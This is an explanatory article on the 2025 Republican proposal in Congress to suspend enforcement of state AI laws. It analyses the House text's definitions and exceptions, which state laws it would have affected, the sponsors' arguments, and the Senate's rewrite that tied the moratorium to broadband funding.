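# The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws: its Republican sponsors and their case for suspending laws already enacted

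## What the House moratorium said and which state laws it would have suspended

The moratorium on state AI laws was a proposal in Congress in May and June 2025 to stop states and localities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for a fixed period. House Republicans put a ten-year version into the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Both versions would have applied to laws states had already enacted as well as future ones.

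Three Republicans did the most to advance the idea. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and released the text on Sunday, May 11. Jay Obernolte of California, a committee member who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, defended it in debate. Cruz, of Texas, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he had asked technology executives at a hearing the week before whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation.

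Congress can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress usually preempts state rules by legislating on the same subject, but the House bill contained no federal rules for AI companies. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), called preemption without such rules uncommon, though it did not think separate federal AI legislation was legally necessary. A group of state legislators argued that the ban probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Obernolte answered that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

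The sponsors chose to move the ban through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate. Republicans held 53 Senate seats. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill if it has no budget effect or a merely incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian advises on the objection, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

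This explains the moratorium's odd position in the bill, as subsection (c) of Section 43201. Subsections (a) and (b) gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, and Obernolte told the committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, Washington director of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected critics to find the connection contrived. His *Policy analysis* sets out the procedural argument in detail. The wording partly supports that criticism, because nothing in subsection (c) made the ban depend on the department buying anything.

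### The ban, the definitions and the exceptions

The version of *H.R. 1* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have barred states and their political subdivisions, such as counties and cities, from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have lasted ten years from the bill's enactment.

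The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws once the federal act took effect, regardless of when those laws were enacted. A ban on enacting AI laws would have left earlier statutes alone. The drafters could have spared those statutes by limiting the ban to laws enacted after some date, but they included no such clause. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and the old ones would have stayed on the books, but no state attorney general could have enforced either for ten years. Consumer Reports, the consumer advocacy group, read the text this way as soon as it came out.

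Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024. In the week of the committee vote, he defended a moratorium on "NEW state regulatory enactments" in a post that Hendrix quotes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Cruz and others cited as a precedent, stopped states from imposing new taxes, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The House text went further than either, because it would also have suspended laws already enacted.

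DLA Piper noted that the text left unclear whether states could pursue violations from the ten-year suspension once it ended. This would have mattered to a company deciding in 2026 whether to comply with a suspended law.

The bill's definitions were broad. It used a 2020 federal definition of "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. An "artificial intelligence system" could be a data system, hardware, a tool or a utility, provided that it used AI for at least part of its operation. An "automated decision system" was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issued "a simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That last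 definition does not require AI, so a conventional credit-scoring formula would seem to meet it.

The moratorium would therefore have affected privacy law too. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy statutes had provisions specific to automated decisions. States could not have enforced those provisions, but the rest of each statute would have stayed in force if courts could separate the two. He was unsure whether the moratorium covered narrower laws, such as Illinois's biometric data statute.

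Against this breadth stood a "rule of construction" listing what the ban would not touch:

- **(A)(i)** Laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or ease its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, permitting, zoning and procurement in a way that helps its adoption.
- **(A)(ii)** Laws that impose no substantive requirement on AI, whether of design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation or fees. A requirement does not count against a law if it comes from federal law, or if a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions.
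- **(A)(iii)** Laws that impose no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable technology without AI.
- **(B)** Any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty.

The sponsors based their assurances on (A)(ii). Obernolte said that if consumer protection laws on fraud and deception do not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that", the IAPP reported. Zweifel-Keegan, working from the May 11 text, also read the listed items as separate exemptions, so a law would need to satisfy only one.

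The grammar supports that reading less well, because the word before (A)(iii) is "and". Read literally, the text required a law to meet all three conditions, and a general fraud statute, which does nothing to promote AI, would fail the first. A court might well have accepted the reply that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI models and so needs no exception. But the "and" is hard to dismiss as a drafting error, because the House had just revised the conjunctions. The May 11 text joined four items with a single "and", which on a literal reading required a law both to ease deployment and to streamline procedures. The later version put "or" between those two and kept "and" for the rest.

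### From the committee to the House floor

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved Subtitle C, on communications, which contained the moratorium, by 29 to 24, according to *Full Committee Markup* (2025), the official record of its session on May 13 and 14. Some accounts give the tally as 30 to 24, but that was the vote on Subtitle D, on health. Before approving Subtitle C, the committee rejected, by 24 to 29, an amendment from its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, to strike the moratorium.

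The House Budget Committee voted down the whole package on May 16, but Republicans revived it within days, and the moratorium's wording changed before it reached the House floor. The May 11 text, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), covered any law "regulating" AI. The U.S. Congress' *Comparative Print*, which marks the later revisions, shows that word replaced with "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating". The change probably had little effect, since a law that limits AI also regulates it.

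The revisers also limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce", which tied it more firmly to Congress's constitutional power. Nearly all commercial AI crosses state lines, so the rules most likely to escape the ban were those a state sets for software that its own agencies build and use. Zweifel-Keegan had found it unclear how the ban applied to such software.

The new exception for criminal penalties had the most practical effect of the changes. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the updates followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The revision also removed "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system. Most software was still covered, because "tool" remained and the separate definition of an AI model begins with "a software component".

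The text changed again on May 21, when an amendment printed in the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025) inserted "of that State or a political subdivision thereof" after "law or regulation". The ban then covered only a state's own laws, so its officials could still enforce federal ones. The Rules Committee defeated an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium.

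The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. The vote is poor evidence of how many members wanted state AI laws suspended, because the bill was a tax and spending package that drew far more attention than the moratorium.

### Five state laws under the House text

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, is the clearest example of a law the moratorium would have suspended. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and as of mid-2025 its main duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must also run a risk-management program, complete impact assessments and notify the people affected.

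These systems meet the bill's definitions of both an AI system and an automated decision system. The act's duties are performance and documentation requirements that apply only to AI, so the allowance in (A)(ii) for generally applicable laws does not exempt it. Neither does (B), because the act carries only civil penalties. The House text would have suspended the act before its main duties began.

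Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, saw a partial way around this. He told the IAPP that the state could charge the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice and "leave the words 'automated decision making' out". That might work against a lender that misled its applicants, but it would do little about one that skipped its impact assessment, because no general law requires such an assessment.

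California's AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The requirement was to take effect on January 1, 2026. The moratorium would also have barred the state from enforcing this law, because (A)(ii) lists documentation requirements by name and AB 2013 has no counterpart for ordinary software and no criminal penalty.

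AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property, sue over unlawful business practices. The ban would presumably apply to a prosecutor's suit, since the prosecutor would be enforcing AB 2013 through another statute. Its effect on private suits is less clear, because a private plaintiff is neither a state nor a political subdivision. The mention of "civil liability" in (A)(ii) suggests that the drafters meant to cover private claims too, but the bill had no provision on whether a state court that hears one is "enforcing" the law. DLA Piper treated the effect on private litigation as unsettled.

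That gap matters more for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which depends heavily on private lawsuits. The act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as property, whether the voice in a recording is real or simulated. A singer can sue someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized imitation, or who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorized voices or likenesses.

Whether the House text would have suspended the act was open to dispute. The rule against imitations would probably have survived because it treats a human mimic and a cloning program alike, which is close to what (A)(ii) describes, though a court that read the "and" literally would still have suspended it. The rule on tools was at greater risk of suspension. Its wording is neutral, but by 2025 AI was the obvious target, and there was little comparable technology to compare it with. The criminal exception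 could have saved a provision only to the extent that violating it was a crime. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did not want to risk suspension. "We certainly know that in Tennessee, we need those protections," she said at a hearing on deepfakes, the IAPP reported.

One law the late changes protected was Texas's election deepfake statute, SB 751 of 2019. It makes it a misdemeanor to create a deceptive video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Under the May 11 text, Texas would have had to argue that the statute was generally applicable. It had a fair case, since the statute's definition of a deepfake does not mention AI. In the text that passed, (B) exempted the statute outright.

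Civil deepfake laws had no such protection. The House text would have suspended Wisconsin's law requiring a disclaimer on campaign advertisements that contain AI-generated audio or video, which carries a civil forfeiture of up to $1,000 for violations. Half the states had laws on campaign deepfakes by May 2025, according to a Public Citizen tracker that Fortune (2025) cited. Whether the moratorium would have suspended each law depended largely on whether its penalties were criminal or civil.

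### The dispute over data centers

Opponents also argued that the text would limit local control over data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. In a letter of May 13, 2025, the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures warned that states would lose authority over the permitting, construction and operation of these sites. Opponents repeated the argument during the 2026 election campaign, when Republicans who had voted for the bill were promising voters local control. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from Center for American Progress Action, the advocacy arm of a progressive think tank, makes the argument at length.

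Its argument relies on two passages. The definition of an AI system includes "hardware" and "utility", which could cover the chips in a data center and perhaps its power supply. The first exception exempts laws that streamline "permitting" and "zoning" to help AI adoption. That exemption would make little sense unless some other zoning laws counted as AI regulation. On this reading, New Jersey's 2026 law ordering special electricity rules for certain data centers would have been unenforceable.

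The second passage is the stronger evidence. Still, the phrase "data center" appears nowhere in the moratorium, as Center for American Progress Action concedes. The definition covers hardware that operates *using* AI, which is an awkward description of a building full of processors running someone else's model. "Entered into interstate commerce" also suits a product better than a building. A local rule for all large buildings, or for all data centers whatever they compute, would have had a good claim to be generally applicable, and the New Jersey law may be such a rule. A rule that named AI data centers would have been much easier to challenge.

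At the markup, Guthrie cited data centers that draw their power from a neighboring state as an example of why a patchwork of state AI laws would be unworkable, DLA Piper reported.

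## Why the sponsors wanted existing laws covered

The idea behind the moratorium began as a pause on new rules. In May 2024 Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would limit "burdensome new federal AI mandates" and a "looming patchwork" of state and local laws. Thierer then took the idea to a working group of Guthrie's committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Hendrix points out that Cruz later used the same phrase when he questioned technology executives, a year after Thierer's 2024 proposal. Guthrie credited the House language to Obernolte and other members of the AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

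Unlike Thierer's plan, the House text put no limit on federal rules and covered laws that states had already enacted. Thierer kept describing the moratorium as a pause on new laws, and in written testimony that May he called for a moratorium on "confusing new AI mandates".

Some business supporters were more direct. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, backed a pause on enforcing "both future and existing" state laws, in a statement that Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee republished in its *ICYMI*. The federation also said there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", which is an odd reason to stop enforcement, because people learn little from laws that aren't enforced.

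The sponsors rarely gave separate reasons for covering existing laws. They argued that federal AI rules should override state ones in general, and some of their arguments justify suspending enacted laws much better than others do.

### Fifty sets of rules, or one state's rules

Guthrie set out the patchwork argument in a statement that a colleague read for him at a subcommittee hearing on May 21, 2025. He said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, which varied widely in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. The official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), records his argument that small companies would struggle more than large companies to cope with fifty sets of rules.

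Cruz made this argument too. In *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of his revised text, he also objected that one state acting alone "should not have the power to set AI rules for the entire country". Thierer called this the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. A company that finds it impractical to build a separate product for California will follow California's rules everywhere, so people in the other 49 states will live under rules their own representatives never voted on.

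These complaints call for different remedies. A ban on new laws would keep the number of differing state laws small, but it might increase one large state's influence, because it would protect the states that had legislated first and stop the others from responding. Cruz's complaint about one large state is therefore the better argument for suspending existing laws. It fits awkwardly with the complaint about fifty differing laws, though, since a company that follows California's rules nationwide has only one standard to meet on that subject.

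The count of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of existing laws, because most bills never pass and those that haven't passed impose no duties. By June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted at least 75 AI measures that year, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by Tuquero (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. That is roughly one for every thirteen bills, and some legislatures were still in session.

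Many of the 75 had little to do with building AI models. Tuquero found that most enacted laws concerned health, government use, crime, employment, elections and the courts. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the May hearing that about half of the states' proposed legislation dealt with deepfakes. A rule on campaign videos does not conflict with one on hospital software, even if both count as AI laws.

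The evidence on cost was weaker. Meta told the White House that state rules would raise compliance costs, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was hard to see how his company could comply with fifty sets of regulations. Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reported that Thierer told the hearing European businesses spend about 40% of their IT budgets on regulatory compliance. That figure may show that heavy regulation is expensive, but it doesn't measure the cost of differences between state laws, because Europe has a single AI Act covering the whole bloc.

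Late in 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had still not published a quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost businesses, and asked the state to produce one (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

Colorado's revised law on automated decisions and California's regulations on them now diverge. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, with what Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "vastly different thresholds". A company can comply with both, so they do not strictly conflict, but it still has to work out which of its systems fall under which rules, and that is the burden the sponsors had in mind.

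Some opponents agreed that a patchwork of state laws was a problem. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the moratorium's sharpest critics, said at the hearing that it was bad for innovation, business and consumers. Ned Lamont, Connecticut's Democratic governor, had publicly expressed concern about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". Democrats mainly disagreed with the sponsors about what should happen in the meantime.

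### Why Obernolte wanted to act before the states did

At a hearing in April 2025, Obernolte said that Congress had a "limited amount of legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead. In May he cited privacy law as an example of what happens when they do, calling it an "object lesson" in why AI needed a moratorium. Congress had tried for years to pass a privacy law that would override state ones, and he blamed the states for the failure: "They feel a creative ownership over their frameworks."

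The sponsors' argument that state laws become harder to replace over time applies most directly to existing laws. A state that has enforced an AI statute for five years has staff who administer it, companies that have paid to comply with it and politicians who campaign on it. All of them have reasons to resist a federal replacement. A ban on only new laws would let the most committed states, including California and Colorado, build this kind of support. The main duties of Colorado's act had not yet taken effect in May 2025, so suspending it at that point would have disturbed fewer people than suspending it later.

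Democrats on the committee explained the privacy bill's failure differently. Trahan said that Republican leaders "killed the bill" in 2024 after large technology companies lobbied against it, and Pallone gave the same account. The two explanations are compatible, but if Pallone and Trahan are even partly right, taking the states out of the dispute would not have been enough to get a federal law passed.

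The California Privacy Protection Agency's letter opposing the moratorium offers some evidence for Obernolte's view, since it defended the state's framework much as he would have predicted. The agency also pointed out that federal medical and financial privacy laws let states add stronger protections. It objected to a federal law that would lower California's standards, which those laws do not do. Letting states add protections is incompatible with the single national standard Obernolte wanted.

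On June 3, 2025, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all fifty states signed a letter against the moratorium. Many of them came from states with no broad AI law to protect. They seem to have been defending their authority to legislate, and suspending particular laws would hardly have made them less protective of it. Congress was still working on privacy a year later, when a House subcommittee took up the SECURE Data Act. In *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*, Hendrix (2026) describes the bill as the latest in a line of attempts.

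### Small firms and competition with China

Obernolte rejected the charge that the moratorium was a gift to large technology companies. He said those companies could cope with a thousand state laws but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst agreed, telling the hearing that the largest firms have "buildings full of lawyers".

Compliance plausibly weighs more heavily on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. Reading a statute takes as long for a firm with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. This is a reason to relieve small firms of existing laws as well as new ones, but a weaker reason to relieve a company like Google. The moratorium had no size limit, and OpenAI, Meta and Google had all argued that state rules would hold the technology back. States can also exempt small firms themselves. California's rules on automated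 decisions, for example, apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law, which determines coverage partly by revenue and the amount of data a business handles.

Kak added that small businesses buy AI as well as build it, and that they need protection from sellers whose software does not work as advertised. She called much of the market "snake-oil salesmen".

The sponsors' broadest argument was about competition with China. *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that Guthrie told a lunch audience in June 2025, "We have to beat China," and said this would take brainpower, capital, energy and "the right regulatory structure". Cruz said on CNBC that a fifty-state patchwork of laws would drive AI development abroad and cause America to lose the race. Tuquero reported that Obernolte thought letting state rules pile up was "the fastest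 way to secure Chinese dominance of AI".

If state laws slow American developers, they do so regardless of when they were passed, so the argument about competition with China applies to existing laws too. However, it lacks a link between particular laws and that competition. Requiring companies that train advanced models to file reports could conceivably slow them down, but it is much harder to see how Wisconsin's disclaimer on campaign advertisements helps China. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, who supported the moratorium, told the May hearing that private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was twelve times China's, and that American developers had produced 40 leading models to China's 15. States were already passing AI laws that year, but few of the broad ones had taken effect, so these figures do not show what the laws would have done.

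Contrary to Tuquero, Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argued that models designed with safety in mind do less harm, are trusted more and so attract more users. He offered no measurements either.

### Would general laws have been enough?

The sponsors also argued that suspending AI laws would do the public little harm, because generally applicable laws would still protect people. When 40 attorneys general asked Congress to reject the moratorium, Obernolte told Privacy Daily that their argument about consumer protection was "spurious". At the hearing he advised critics to read the bill, which exempted generally applicable laws.

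Frazier and Thierer (2025) give the fullest version of this case in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They list the laws that would remain in force, including those on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products, and quote a 2024 statement by the Massachusetts attorney general that such laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". If that is right, a state could still sue a lender whose software discriminates, and a separate AI statute would partly duplicate the state's existing laws.

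Kak doubted that the exception was as safe as the sponsors said. She told The Markup (2025) that reading it to preserve state privacy law was reasonable but risky: "We can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way." She also objected to relying on lawsuits because they are slow and expensive, come after the damage, and can't remedy some of it. She described the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot.

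Frazier and Thierer concede that if a state required impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could override that requirement. But duties of this kind are most of what an AI-specific law adds, so suspending them would spare companies the cost and deprive the public of the added protection. The sponsors could fairly say that the public would keep a good deal of protection, but they could not consistently claim that the suspended laws were a heavy burden and also required nothing new.

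Frazier and Thierer's advice to states shows how little room the moratorium would have left them to legislate. They suggest that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its general anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". But the House text covered automated decision systems by name, whether or not they used AI, so it would probably have suspended that law too. To be safe, the state would have needed a rule that applied equally to software and human loan officers.

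### The internet tax precedent

Cruz's main historical example was a 1998 law he called the "ten-year internet tax moratorium". He credited it and other decisions of the period with the growth of the American internet economy. Thierer cited the same law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, and told the May hearing that an AI moratorium "would work in a similar fashion".

The original internet tax moratorium lasted three years. It expired in October 2001 (Maguire and Noto, *Internet Taxation*, Congressional Research Service, 2005), and Congress then renewed it several times, once for seven years, before making it permanent in 2016. The total eventually passed ten years, but no fixed term was that long, so Congress had to vote again to keep the moratorium going. The 1998 act also created a commission to study the subject, with eight of its nineteen seats reserved for state and local governments,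 while the AI moratorium had no such body.

The treatment of existing laws differs more. Section 1104 of the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) exempts any tax on internet access that a state "generally imposed and actually enforced" before October 1, 1998. Ten states and the District of Columbia were already taxing access in spring 1998, and the clause let them continue. Later amendments extended this exemption until June 30, 2020, more than 21 years after the act passed.

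Congress also debated whether to override the older taxes, while the AI moratorium's sponsors mostly avoided the equivalent debate about existing laws. In 2003 the House voted to end the exemption for those taxes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the affected governments would lose $80 million to $120 million a year. The Senate refused, and the 2004 renewal kept the older taxes in place. Connecticut, Iowa, Tennessee and the District of Columbia dropped theirs voluntarily.

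Cruz's comparison is partly sound. The 1998 act also banned "multiple or discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, and Section 1104 spares only taxes on internet access. A tax that singled out online sales could therefore be challenged even if it was already in force. An AI-specific law resembles that kind of tax because it treats one technology differently from its competitors. But the precedent counts against him on the internet access taxes that states were openly collecting, because the act let those continue.

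Other precedents would have supported his case better. Frazier and Thierer cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred any state "statute or regulation" that kept companies from offering telecommunications services, and a 1994 law that overrode state economic regulation of trucking. As they describe it, neither ban was limited to future laws. But AI had no federal regulator equivalent to the Federal Communications Commission, which oversaw telecommunications.

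### Nothing to replace the suspended laws

Most opponents objected to the lack of a federal replacement. In his statement for the May 21 hearing, Pallone complained that Republicans were suspending laws already on the books "without any proposed replacement". Kathy Castor of Florida called it putting the cart before the horse. Doris Matsui of California, who called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers", pointed to state laws against harms for which there was no clear federal protection. The attorneys general made a similar case in their letter. Castor summarized it at the hearing, saying that states had passed laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls in the absence of federal action.

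Members of both parties raised this objection. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, who later negotiated with Cruz over the Senate text, said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", the IAPP reported. She accepted preemption in principle but wanted Congress to pass the federal law first.

This objection applies specifically to suspending existing laws. People would lose some of their current protection on the first day, and how long they went without it would depend on Congress. Blocking only new laws would leave that protection in place.

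Congress's record gave opponents reason to doubt that it would produce a standard. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, noted at the markup that Congress had enacted none of the proposals from Obernolte's own AI task force. Pallone added that the task force's report had recommended a study of preemption and advised Congress to be precise about its scope. Guthrie hoped to find a standard but did not claim that one was ready, saying at the markup, "I'm not saying we have."

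Obernolte agreed with much of this. At the markup he said, "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," and that Congress needed to "get its act together". A week later he told the subcommittee that nobody wanted the pause to last ten years, adding, "I would love to see this be months, not years." He said the length was meant to send a message, so that everyone would be "motivated to come to the table". In June, Guthrie promised, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing," and also said that the pause needed to last only until his committee had written a standard.

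A moratorium might motivate Congress to act, according to an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets. While states legislate, members of Congress can point to them and avoid hard decisions. "Remove that escape hatch", according to the essay, and the pressure on Congress to write a good law grows.

Trahan expected the reverse, and the incentives seem to support her view. A company that wants federal rules because it dislikes fifty sets of state rules loses that reason once the state rules stop applying. For ten years, anyone content with no AI-specific rules would only have had to block federal legislation, which usually takes 41 votes in the Senate. The House text also did not hold the sponsors to their assurances. It would not have ended the pause if Congress missed a deadline, and it kept the term at ten years, although Colorado's governor,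 Jared Polis, preferred two to four.

Frazier and Thierer argued instead that no replacement was necessary. They say that when Congress overrode state rules in the 1990s, it set up no new regime and left the field "mostly free to develop" under general law. Heather argued that Europe "would never allow" its member states to regulate AI separately. But Europe gave its members a common AI law, and the House bill did not include one.

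Guthrie cited one case in which Congress had acted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as a model of a narrow law that fills a specific gap. The act covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The House had passed it by 409 to 2, and President Trump had signed it two days before the hearing. Kak replied that states had legislated on deepfakes well before Congress did.

### What Colorado did with its own law

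The sponsors used Colorado as their main example of a state that had gone too far. Governor Jared Polis had signed its AI Act in 2024 despite voicing misgivings, and he later called for federal preemption and endorsed the moratorium. The case for federal suspension would be stronger if a state could not fix a law that its own governor disliked.

Colorado legislators had worked on revising the 2024 act since Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They first delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. Then, on May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one.

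The new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026) and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). It mainly keeps requirements for transparency and documentation, and rights for consumers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

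Colorado's revision is good evidence that a state can correct its own statute with support from both parties. It is less clear that Colorado would have done so without federal pressure. Ropes & Gray attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government as well as from Polis, so a defender of the moratorium could say that the threat of preemption helped. The correction also took two years, during which companies had to prepare for duties that never applied.

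Colorado's legislators made their law less demanding, but it still differs from every other state's. A company that operates in both Colorado and California will have two sets of rules to follow.

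## The broadband funding condition and the moratorium's defeat

Cruz had to rewrite the House ban for the Senate bill because it neither spent nor saved federal money. That left it open to an objection under the Byrd rule, which Republicans lacked the votes to waive. Bobby Kogan, a budget specialist at the Center for American Progress, said a standalone moratorium "almost certainly runs afoul" of the rule. An aide to Cruz's committee confirmed that the rule had prompted the rewrite, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*.

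Arnold and Bullock (2025) explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a provision can satisfy the Byrd rule if it is a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Cruz therefore needed to attach the moratorium to federal spending, and he chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divides the money among 56 states and territories by formula.

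By the end of 2024 NTIA had "obligated" all of this money, meaning it had legally committed it to the states. But Weiner (2025), the agency's former chief counsel, notes in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* that states could not draw most of it until NTIA approved their final plans.

Cruz proposed adding $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and requiring states that took the money to suspend their AI laws. As he described the plan, a state could keep enforcing its laws by turning the money down.

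Tying the moratorium to broadband funding weakened it as a way to restrain California, which Cruz had given as a main reason for it. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, shared Cruz's dislike of California's rules. But they pointed out in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that California's entire BEAD award was $1.9 billion, against an annual state budget of about $327 billion. New York's was $664.6 million, against roughly $254 billion. Both could afford to refuse the money, unlike small conservative states with large rural populations. Even a supporter of pausing state AI laws, quoted in ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD*, called the link to broadband money "a bad precedent", though perhaps the least harmful option that Senate procedure allowed.

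### How the Senate text changed in June

| | June 5 | June 25 | June 29–30 (Blackburn-Cruz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| Who had to suspend AI laws | Every state | States receiving BEAD money committed after enactment | States receiving part of the new $500 million |
| Money at stake | All BEAD money | In dispute: the new $500 million or all BEAD money | All of a state's BEAD money, but only if it had taken some of the new $500 million |
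| State laws spared | Laws easing AI deployment; generally applicable laws | Similar, with assurances from Cruz's office about tech-neutral laws | Similar, with child safety, likeness and some other subjects named, subject to a test of "undue or disproportionate burden" |
| Certification of compliance | Every state, in its first BEAD report | Every state, in its first, twice-yearly and final reports | The same reports, but only for states that had taken new money |

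The June 5 text did not yet offer the choice that Cruz described. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints it in full. Subsection (p) withheld BEAD money from states that did not comply with the moratorium, but subsection (q) separately barred every "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws. Every state was an eligible entity, so even a state that refused the money could not have enforced its AI laws.

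In the June 25 version, Cruz's committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and limited it, in subsection (q), to states to which NTIA committed money on or after the date of enactment. The bill also reserved $25 million of the new funds for NTIA to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. States would have had to use those contracts or find terms at least as good.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

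Cruz's office maintained that the condition applied only to the new money. A state would have to pause enforcement "if and only if" it chose to take some of the $500 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary. A spokesperson gave the legal reasoning in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025), saying that NTIA had already obligated all the original funds and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the provision applied only to the unobligated $500 million. However, the budget office estimates costs and has no say over how NTIA would use the powers in the text.

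Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. Her staff relied on three clauses of the June 25 text:

- Subsection (p) blocked the commitment of any money "made available to carry out this section" to a state or "any other subgrantee" that was not in compliance. "This section" is the entire BEAD statute.
- A new deobligation clause let NTIA take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the pause, without limiting this to new funds.
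- The reporting clause required every state to certify compliance, including states that had refused the new money.

Cantwell applied these clauses to Utah in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. NTIA had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed the money on to internet providers. Utah had a law requiring certain businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not pay its providers until it certified that it was complying with the pause. If it kept enforcing its law, NTIA could take back the $317 million and either reissue it with the condition attached or give it to states that had agreed to suspend their laws.

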